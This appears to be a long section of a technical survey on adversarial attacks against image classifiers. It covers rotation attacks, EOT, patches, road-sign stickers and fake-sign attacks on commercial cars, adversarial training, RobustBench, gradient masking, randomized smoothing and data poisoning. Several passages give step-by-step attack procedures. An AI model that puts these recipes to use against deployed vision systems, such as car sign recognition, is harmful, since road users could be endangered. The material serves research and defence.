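Ten random guesses at the angle and shifts beat 200 gradient steps on all three datasets, whereas gradient steps work better for pixel changes. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shifts vary, and the gradient search gets stuck on one of them. Grid search is practical because only three numbers vary. It also doesn't need the model's weights, so anyone who can submit 775 versions of an image and read the labels can run it.

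To test whether rotations and shifts cause errors only by pushing parts of an image out of the frame, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. A grid search over rotations and shifts still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet. Training against small pixel changes did not reliably help. An MNIST network trained this way kept only 1.20% accuracy under attack, less than an ordinarily trained network.

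The random changes matter even without an attacker, because objects in real photographs are not always upright and centred. One random rotation and shift lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 32 percentage points.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

Changes in viewpoint can also make an attack fail. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that they still fooled a classifier, but the phone faced the page almost straight on. Lu and colleagues then argued that such attacks would fail under realistic conditions, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019).

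Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, responded with expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of optimising the change for one view, the attacker optimises its average effect over many:

maximise the average over t of [log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ × distance(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x′ is the altered image, and t is a random transformation that imitates a photograph by changing the angle, distance or lighting, or by adding camera noise. Instead of setting a fixed budget, the second term penalises how different the object looks to the camera, averaged over views. It measures this difference in a colour space where colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people.

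The attack repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations and apply each to the current image.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective back through each transformation to the original pixels, and average the results.
3. Move the pixels along the averaged gradient and clip them to legal values.

Suppose one sticker gives the target class a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from the side, while another gives 60% from both. An attacker who optimised only the front view would choose the first. The average log-probability is −2.31 for the first and −0.51 for the second, so an attacker using EOT would choose the second.

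For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface, and t renders the object in a random pose. Each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of the pattern's pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with full access to its weights and picked target classes at random. They altered 1,000 ImageNet images and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. The network gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 0.9%. For 200 simulated 3D objects, it gave the target label 83.4% of the time on average.

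They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and gave it other wrong labels in 16. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and gave it other wrong labels in 31. It had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Two objects are a small sample, but they show that these attacks can work across changing viewpoints. Making an attack robust to more kinds of transformation generally requires a larger change to the object.

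### Patches

An adversarial patch drops the limit on the size of the change and restricts its area instead. The attacker can give the pixels inside the patch any colour but cannot touch the rest of the image. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used a form of EOT to make a patch p that works in any scene:

maximise the average over x, t and l of log P(target class | A(p, x, l, t))

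The operator A rotates and scales the patch according to t, then pastes it over image x at location l. Averaging over images as well as placements forces the patch to work regardless of the rest of the scene. Unlike a backdoor trigger, the patch needs no poisoned training data.

The researchers trained patches for the class "toaster" and pasted them at random places in ImageNet test images, using 400 images for each patch size. One white-box patch targeted a single network, and another targeted five at once. For the black-box test, they trained a patch on four networks and tried it on the fifth. The control, an ordinary picture of a toaster, was much less effective than the patches, so the patches did not work merely by adding a toaster to the image.

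In a physical demonstration by Brown and colleagues, VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. After they put a printed patch beside the banana, VGG16 classified the image as a toaster with 99% confidence. They suggest that a network trained to give one label per image learns to detect the most salient object, and that the patch is more salient than any real object.

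The printed patch was less effective against a third-party phone app, fooling it only when the patch filled a large part of the picture. The researchers had not optimised the patch's colours for printing, so this may reflect poor colour reproduction as well as poor transfer. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) later used the same ensemble method to produce a benchmark of patches that developers can paste into images to test their networks.

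### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked road signs with stickers designed to pass for graffiti. Their method, RP2, solves

minimise λ × size of (M·δ) + NPS + average over i of loss(f(x_i + T_i(M·δ)), target)

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the change δ off the background. The images x_i include synthetic variations and real photographs of signs at different distances and angles, and T_i moves the sticker with the sign. The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. To position the stickers, the researchers first ran the optimisation over the whole sign with a penalty that favours concentrated changes, then placed the mask where the changes clustered.

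"Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification" (Eykholt et al., 2018) tested attacks on two classifiers that the researchers built. LISA-CNN recognised 17 kinds of US sign with 91% test accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mainly on German signs, reached 95.7%. In the stationary test, they photographed a stop sign from 15 combinations of angle and distance, at 5 to 40 feet. In the drive-by test, they filmed it from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the network read the stop sign as a speed limit chosen in advance. They counted only views in which the network recognised the clean sign.

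| Change to the stop sign | Network | Stationary test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full poster with a subtle change | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling written graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

Eykholt and colleagues had access to the networks' weights and cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it had during optimisation. With less careful cropping, the black and white stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, though they still produced a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

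A car has to find a sign before it can classify it. Systems called detectors do both, locating and labeling objects in a whole scene. Lu and colleagues reported that the stop-sign stickers did not fool the detectors of the time, but Eykholt and colleagues later adapted RP2 to attack a detector.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, using printed signs and without knowledge of the car's software. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks generalise. They drove four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from top-selling US brands, past stop signs and 25 mph signs in a rooftop car park.

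The researchers recreated three published attacks, including the detector version of RP2, and used two public detectors to craft stickers meant to hide a sign from the car rather than change its label. They ran 30 tests, three times each, covering the combinations of attack, detector, car and the signs each car supports. The attacks failed in every run of 28 tests and succeeded in every run of the other two, which both targeted the stop-sign function of one car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks in the original papers.

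Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success. The original papers averaged success over individual video frames, while Wang and colleagues counted a success only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. They found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. After detecting a sign for one second, these cars still registered it when the researchers hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot.

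A hiding attack on such a car must succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An attack that makes the car see a nonexistent sign needs to succeed only once. If f_1 to f_m are the success rates at m such moments, then

success at hiding a sign = f_1 × f_2 × … × f_m

success at faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f_1) × (1 − f_2) × … × (1 − f_m)

If an attack has a 50% success rate at each of five moments, hiding succeeds 3.1% of the time and faking succeeds 96.9% of the time. The researchers applied the hiding formula to white-box attacks on public detectors. RP2 hid a stop sign in 100% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in 10% at 5 to 10 metres. Its success rate averaged 56.8% over all distances, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 6.6%. The formulas treat the moments as independent, which is doubtful when the sticker and the network stay the same.

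Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The researchers drove at only 5 mph for safety, so a car starting 50 metres away had about 22 seconds to detect the sign, compared with under 4 seconds at 30 mph. The extra time probably made it harder to hide the sign from the cars with memory. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own software are another likely cause, but the software is secret.

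A newer test fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design patterns that look like logos or street art but are identified by a detector as traffic signs. An attacker could put one on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against the systems of two leading car brands, across two types of sign, and its success rate averaged 83.3% in wider physical tests. The 6.67% figure therefore applies only to hiding attacks and doesn't show that commercial systems are generally safe from physical attacks.

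### What printing and viewpoint still cost

Printers and cameras limit how precisely an attacker can control the image. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) found that printers reproduced a patch's colours inaccurately, and that photographs of an unchanged laboratory scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed noticeably. Athalye and colleagues optimised their turtle in simulation, so the paper's conclusion that attackers must optimise patches using physical captures is too strong. However, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that its adversarial camouflage was less successful on a 1:18 model car than in simulation. The physical success rates were 65.71% to 72.76% against three groups of models, and the paper attributes the decline mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

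Many studies paste a patch into photographs digitally instead of printing it. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, compared this method with photographs of real patches in seven scenes. For close views from a steep angle, digital pasting could give a high success rate where the real patch almost never worked. They then built three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes, put a fixed patch in each and moved a virtual camera around it. A patch that succeeded from the view used to design it often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances. EOT widened that range when its transformations reflected the geometry of the scene.

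Sticker attacks still work on some current networks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used RP2 to design two paper bars covering about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. The researchers tested photographs of the sign from four distances on two convolutional networks and two transformers, none of them used to design the bars. The networks classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 of 16 after training with the paper's defence. Sixteen cases from one sign are too few for a reliable rate, and the test did not include stickers adapted to the defence.

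## The accuracy that hardened classifiers keep under evasion

A white-box attacker can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy from over 90% to zero with changes that people barely notice. Developers can limit the damage by hardening the network, usually by training it on adversarial examples. The best hardened networks classify about three quarters of CIFAR-10 images correctly under standard attacks, but hardening takes a lot of computation and somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images.

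### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the most damaging version that an attacker could make of it. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over w the average over (x, y) of [max over r of loss(f_w(x + r), y)], with the size of r at most ε

The maximum inside the brackets is the evasion problem, which the developer now solves in the attacker's place. The minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe a common recipe for CIFAR-10:

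1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget of 8/255 to each.
2. Run 10 PGD steps of size 2/255 against the network's current weights.
3. Update the weights by gradient descent on the altered images, then move on to the next batch.

The attack has to run again for every batch because an image that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. With 10 attack steps, a training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

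Many developers use a variant called TRADES. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus β times a measure of how much the network's output changes when the attack alters the image. In principle, a larger β increases robustness and lowers accuracy on clean images.

Hardening lowers clean accuracy partly because it stops the network from using some helpful cues. In the earlier example of cats and dogs with opposite checkerboard patterns, a hardened network learns to ignore the pattern, so it misclassifies clean photographs in which the pattern is the only clear sign of the animal.

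Researchers disagree about how much of the loss in clean accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that Tsipras and colleagues argued from theory that the loss is inherent, while others have argued that robustness and accuracy can be reconciled. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) proposes an addition to adversarial training and still reports a modest decrease in clean accuracy.

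A shortage of training images accounts for some of the accuracy that hardened classifiers lose. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) hardened a vision transformer on mixtures of CIFAR-10 photographs and generated images. With the photographs alone, it reached 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under 40 steps of PGD. When nine tenths of the images were generated, it reached 94.40% and 73.77%. In a separate test, raising β, the weight that training gives to robustness, from 2 to 6 reduced clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.22% to 70.69%.

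### How the public leaderboard scores a network

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a leaderboard for comparing hardened networks under the same attack. The attacker knows the whole network and has an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, or 4/255 on ImageNet. A separate ranking uses an L2 budget of 0.5. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves, applying each of its four attacks only to the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones.

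A second column gives the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced, because a better attack may find errors that AutoAttack missed. Stronger attacks can lower the measured accuracy of even well-studied networks. A TRADES network kept 56.8% accuracy in the white-box tests by Dong and colleagues, while RobustBench lists what appears to be the same network, judging by its matching clean accuracy, at 53.08%.

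Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from their leaderboard: those whose gradients with respect to the image are zero, those that make random choices while classifying, and those that run an optimisation for each image. These features often make gradient attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust, and no standard attack handles them reliably. The rule excludes networks such as RSE, whose internal noise disrupted the score-based attacks described earlier. As a result, the leaderboard consists mostly of adversarially trained networks and gives little information about other defences.

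### The price of hardening and the loss under attack

Hardening a network lowers its accuracy on clean images, which affects every user even if no one attacks. An attacker can then lower accuracy further on the images they alter. Papers on robustness usually report the hardened network's accuracy with and without an attack, which measures only the loss from the attack. Bunzel estimated the loss from hardening by comparing 186 networks from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or similar architecture.

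| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Clean accuracy lost to hardening | Same, exact matches only | Mean robust accuracy | Further loss under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points | 53.44% | 34.05 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points | 76.36% | 15.43 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points | 32.12% | 34.49 points |
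| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points | 46.69% | 26.43 points |

The figures for accuracy lost to hardening are approximate. Many of the architectures have no published accuracy for an ordinary version, so Bunzel substituted a related architecture in 94 of 184 matches. All 30 ImageNet matches are exact, but only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 matches are, so the 17.47-point loss on CIFAR-100 is the least certain figure.

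The estimates of accuracy lost to hardening on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may also be too low. Many of the hardened networks trained on extra or generated images, whereas the ordinary networks mostly used the standard training set. Gains from the additional data therefore offset part of the loss.

A developer who could deploy any ordinary network gives up more accuracy by choosing a hardened one. The best ordinary networks reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet, and the average hardened network is 12.01, 29.47 and 17.88 points behind them. Part of that gap comes from the better architectures of the best ordinary networks.

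A rough calculation shows when hardening is worthwhile. Suppose that white-box attackers alter a share p of all incoming images and that an ordinary network gets every altered image wrong. Hardening raises overall accuracy if

p × robust accuracy > (1 − p) × clean accuracy lost to hardening

With the L-infinity averages in the table, p must exceed about 12% on CIFAR-10, 15% on ImageNet and 35% on CIFAR-100 for hardening to be worthwhile. The CIFAR-100 threshold is 30% if only exact matches count. These thresholds apply when all errors are equally harmful. If an error that an attacker wants does ten times as much harm as an accidental one, the threshold is much lower, about 1.4% on CIFAR-10.

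The averages also combine strong and weak defences. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 networks keep less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the other 94 average 55.7%.

Developers can recover some clean accuracy by combining an ordinary network with a hardened one. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists one such combination, MixedNUTS, at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. The leading hardened network has 75.22% and 42.66%, so the combination gains nearly eight points on clean images and loses less than one under attack.

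### How far larger networks and more data can help

Clean and robust accuracy have risen together since 2018. The table shows the CIFAR-10 network with the highest best-known robust accuracy from each of five years, as listed by RobustBench in April 2026. All robust accuracy figures are for L-infinity perturbations of at most 8/255.

| Year | Network | Clean accuracy | Best-known robust accuracy |
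|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 (a ResNet with wider layers) on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% under attack. The 2023 network used 50 million generated images, and the 2024 network, by Bartoldson and colleagues, used 300 million.

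To find out how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted the loss to a formula of the form

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that remains however large both become, and it shrinks as the generated images get closer to real ones. The fit suggested that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the previous record holder.

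The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10^21 for their best network. The forecast is weak evidence on its own because it extrapolates to nearly a billion times more computation, but a small test with people gave a similar limit.

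In that test, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network, and on average got about 64% right. If they would also have recognised the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, the attack had made the object look like one of another class, and most of the people classifying them made the same mistake as the network.

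The leaderboard's perturbation budgets are meant to leave the correct label unchanged, but these 727 images break that assumption. Without them, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and estimated human accuracy is 96.46%. Three researchers looking at 32 × 32 images are too few to establish the limit of human accuracy, but part of the remaining error clearly comes from the test itself. The problem is probably specific to strongly hardened networks, which an attacker can often fool only by changing what the picture appears to show.

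Wu and colleagues have since reported higher scores with a larger vision transformer, trained for five times as many passes as their standard model. It reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. Wu and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, and the model was not on the leaderboard in April 2026. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also compares models trained at different scales, but it tests them with random perturbations and image corruptions, so its results are not evidence for or against the predicted limit for white-box attacks.

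### Defences that only hide the gradient

An attack that follows the gradient fails if the gradient does not lead towards an adversarial example, even when one is nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. It occurred in the distilled networks of 2016 because rounding turned their gradients into zeros. Talluri reports that in 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke seven newly published defences that had obscured their gradients in various ways.

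*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examines a defence that feeds several noisy copies of an image, at different resolutions, into one network. The defence combines class scores from several layers of that network using a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and keeps the third-highest one for each class. It seemed to offer robustness close to that of the leading networks without adversarial training.

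Two checks raised doubts about the original evaluation. When the researchers plotted the loss around an image, it was full of spikes that would trap a gradient search. They also modified the network so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example within the budget, but the attack from the original evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

The researchers then strengthened the attack in stages. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each stage, with perturbations limited to L-infinity 8/255, averaged over ten runs on 100 test images.

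| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax, transferred to the real defence | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

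The attack on CIFAR-10 improved most when it targeted a copy of the classifier that averaged the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax. CrossMax keeps only one layer's score for each class, so its gradient probably contains little information about how to mislead the other layers. Averaging restores that information, and an image that fools most layers usually fools CrossMax too. The final figures come from only 100 images and have a sampling error of about three points, which is small compared with the 50-point drop on CIFAR-10.

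An early version of the attack code had its own error. It measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change exceeded the budget. Zhang and colleagues corrected this after the defence's creator found it, and they now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

Gradient masking has also affected the top of the leaderboard. Bunzel names a network with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy as the most robust on CIFAR-10. It is the 2024 WideResNet-94-16 with an addition called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. RobustBench now lists 73.10% for it, because a later attack replaced the awkward MeanSparse step with a smoother approximation when computing gradients. That is slightly less than the same network scores without MeanSparse. Other additions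 to hardened networks have fared no better, including one that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-100:

| Hardened network and addition | Without the addition | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, best-known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 + MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 + MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 + neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
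| WideResNet-70-16 + MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases, the apparent gain disappeared under an attack adapted to the addition. The most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's list also uses MeanSparse, so its 62.12% robust accuracy under AutoAttack (78.80% clean) may be overstated too.

Diffusion-based purification, a more ambitious defence, adds noise to an incoming image and then uses an image generator to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's change too. Talluri reports that in 2025 Kassis and colleagues found two flaws in earlier tests of this defence. The attacks had used incorrect gradients for the noise-removal steps, and the tests had judged each image on a single random run. Once they corrected both flaws, the defence's robustness collapsed, even when the classifier took a majority vote over several runs. Another group independently reached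 the same conclusion.

A single run can overstate robustness considerably. Suppose an altered image fools the purified classifier in 30% of runs. A one-run test will count it as correctly classified 70% of the time, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

Adversarial training can also mask gradients. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues found this in TRADES with certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and β. Hardened networks may also fail against kinds of change they did not train on. Talluri describes a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Judged by the worst attack, the networks did worse than random guessing.

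### Guarantees from random noise

When researchers measure robust accuracy only by running attacks, a new attack can lower it. Randomized smoothing instead gives a guarantee that holds against every attack within a stated L2 distance. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the developer trains a network on noisy images, classifies many noisy copies of each test image (perhaps 1,000), and combines the predictions.

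Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy of the image gets the most common label. If an attacker changes the image by an L2 distance of r, the original and altered images produce overlapping clouds of noisy copies. The overlap limits how far p can fall. For normally distributed noise, p cannot drop below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, so the certified radius is

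R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The developer has to estimate p from a sample. If all 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, or about 64 brightness levels, that gives a certified radius of 0.61. Certifying the leaderboard's L2 budget of 0.5 at this noise level requires a p of at least 97.7%. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that get the correct label and have a radius at least as large as the budget.

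More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides the object and makes errors more likely. This trade-off limits the method's use for L-infinity budgets. An L-infinity change of 8/255 can reach an L2 distance of 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. Certifying that distance with 1,000 copies would require a σ of at least 0.71, or about 180 levels out of 255, even if every copy got the same label.

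Other methods prove robustness by computing a bound on how far the network's scores can move. RobustBench ranks networks by accuracy under attack and does not collect such proofs systematically, but it lists one five-layer network from 2020 with a certified accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255. AutoAttack reduced this network's accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures. Its accuracy on unmodified images is 44.73%, less than half that of the leading network without a proof.

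## Poisoning a small part of the training set to lower overall accuracy

Indiscriminate poisoning affects all of a classifier's users, but it usually lowers accuracy much less than evasion does. Evasion can reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero. Gradient Canceling, a 2023 poisoning attack, adds 1,050 images to 35,000 clean ones, and a CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch on the combined set has about 81% accuracy.

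### One optimisation inside another

The attacker looks for poisoned examples P that give the trained model a high loss on clean images V. With D for the clean training set, the two-level problem from the first section is

maximise over P: L(V, w\*(P)), where w\*(P) minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

The poison affects the loss on V only through the weights, so the derivative of that loss with respect to a poisoned pixel is zero if the weights are held fixed. The attacker needs to work out how changing the pixel would change the weights after retraining.

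Calculus gives the answer when training has a single best solution. At w\*, the gradient of the training loss is zero. If the attacker changes a pixel value x, the weights must shift until the gradient is zero again, so

dw\*/dx = −H⁻¹ × ∂(∇_w L)/∂x

H is the Hessian, a table of the training loss's second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. Suppose a model has a single weight and fits 100 clean numbers and one poisoned number by squared error. The best weight is the mean of all 101 numbers, so raising the poisoned number by 1 raises the weight by 1/101. With 10,000 clean numbers, the same change would raise it by 1/10,001.

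ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian has more than 10^14 entries, too many to store. The formula also assumes one stable minimum, but a deep network has many, and the random seed affects which one training reaches. A large network may also have enough capacity to fit the poisoned examples and still classify clean images correctly.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) sets up a common test for such attacks. The attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training procedure, but not the test images. For CIFAR-10, the paper uses 35,000 of the 50,000 training images for training and keeps the other 15,000 for validation. A poisoning ratio of 3% therefore adds 1,050 images, or 2.9% of the resulting 36,050. At a ratio of 100%, half of the training set is poisoned.

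### Wrong labels

The simplest poison consists of ordinary images with wrong labels. The attacker needs neither gradients nor knowledge of the architecture. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested it on three older types of classifier, each trained on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000. They picked training images at random and gave each a random wrong label. They added no new images, so the percentages below are shares of the whole training set. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

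| Data and classifier | Clean accuracy | Drop at 5% | Drop at 10% | Drop at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 points | 4.15 points | 7.05 points |
| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 84.00% | 2.75 points | 3.55 points | 4.95 points |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 points | 0.35 points | 0.75 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 points | 3.20 points | 5.00 points |
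| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 76.65% | 5.15 points | 6.60 points | 6.00 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 points | 0.60 points | 0.20 points |

These results come from a single random seed. With 2,000 test images, sampling error is half a point to one point, so the random forests may not have lost any accuracy.

Random wrong labels do little harm to a flexible classifier because they are spread across the other classes. If 20% of 800 images of the digit 3 get random wrong labels, 640 keep the correct label and only about 18 get each of the other nine. A linear classifier has fewer ways to fit an occasional mislabelled image without moving its boundary for all the other images.

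Neural networks are even less affected. In their 2022 tests, Lu and colleagues added mislabelled images at a ratio of 3%, replacing each label y with 10 − y. (As stated, this rule leaves 5s correctly labelled.) Accuracy fell by 1.52 points for logistic regression on MNIST, but by only 0.01 for a convolutional network on MNIST and 0.16 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Even at a ratio of 100%, the MNIST network lost only 0.07 points. At that ratio, a fixed rule would label as many 3s "7" as "3", so the small drop suggests that this test used more varied wrong labels.

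An attacker who knows the model can choose which labels to flip. In 2011, Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines by mislabelling images that had no influence on the decision boundary. Once mislabelled, such an image is likely to become one of the few that determine the boundary.

### Optimising the poisoned images

Biggio and colleagues' 2012 attack on support vector machines changes an image's pixels as well as its label. It uses the derivative above to adjust the pixels of one mislabelled image to increase the validation loss.

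Muñoz-González and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks in 2017 with the back-gradient attack, which replaces the exact solution of the training problem with a limited number of gradient steps. The formula for each step contains the poisoned pixels, so the attacker can apply the chain rule backwards through the steps to find how each pixel affects the final weights. This avoids inverting the Hessian, but the attacker still crafts the poisoned images one at a time.

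The original MNIST experiments with the back-gradient attack used 1,000 training images. When Lu and colleagues ran the attack on the full dataset at a poisoning ratio of 3%, accuracy dropped by 2.53 percentage points for logistic regression, 0.37 for a three-layer network and 0.09 for a convolutional network. The attack on the convolutional network took 2,153 hours, about 90 days. In a separate test with two digits, the attack became weaker as the training set grew, even though the ratio stayed at 3%. The same happened with the 2012 attack on support vector machines, so results from very small training sets exaggerate the effect of a fixed share of poison.

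*Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) considers an easier case, in which the developer updates a trained network with new data. The attacker can then simulate one update on the poison instead of a full training run. The paper's direct method changes one pixel value at a time and measures the effect, which takes 784 measurements for each step on an MNIST image. A second method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, to produce the poison. It was up to 239 times faster but lowered accuracy slightly less.

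### Total gradient descent ascent

The attack that Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), also uses an autoencoder but accounts for the developer's retraining more fully:

1. Train an autoencoder to reproduce clean images, so that the poison looks ordinary at first, and train a copy of the victim model on clean data.
2. Feed some of the clean images and their labels into the autoencoder. Its outputs are the poisoned images, which keep the original labels.
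3. Adjust the autoencoder to raise the model's loss on V, taking into account how the model's weights would respond to the poison.
4. Train the model for 20 gradient steps on the clean and poisoned images together, then return to step 2.
5. After the last round, train a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned images and measure its accuracy.

Step 3 uses the inverse Hessian, but the attacker doesn't have to build the Hessian H, only solve H v = ∇_w L(V, w) for the vector v. The conjugate gradient method can approximate v iteratively from products of H with a vector, and each product takes only a small multiple of the computation for an ordinary gradient.

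The attack updates one autoencoder instead of many separate images, so its running time does not depend on the number of poisoned images. It is still slow for large models, taking 162 hours for ResNet-18 with the data split across eight GPUs.

At a poisoning ratio of 3%, TGDA lowered accuracy by 1.11 points for the convolutional network on MNIST and by 5.54 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result had a standard deviation of 0.03 over three runs. A simpler attack that maximised the loss on the whole training set, including the poison, raised the MNIST network's accuracy by 0.42 points. Poison can make that loss high just by being hard to fit, without causing errors on clean images.

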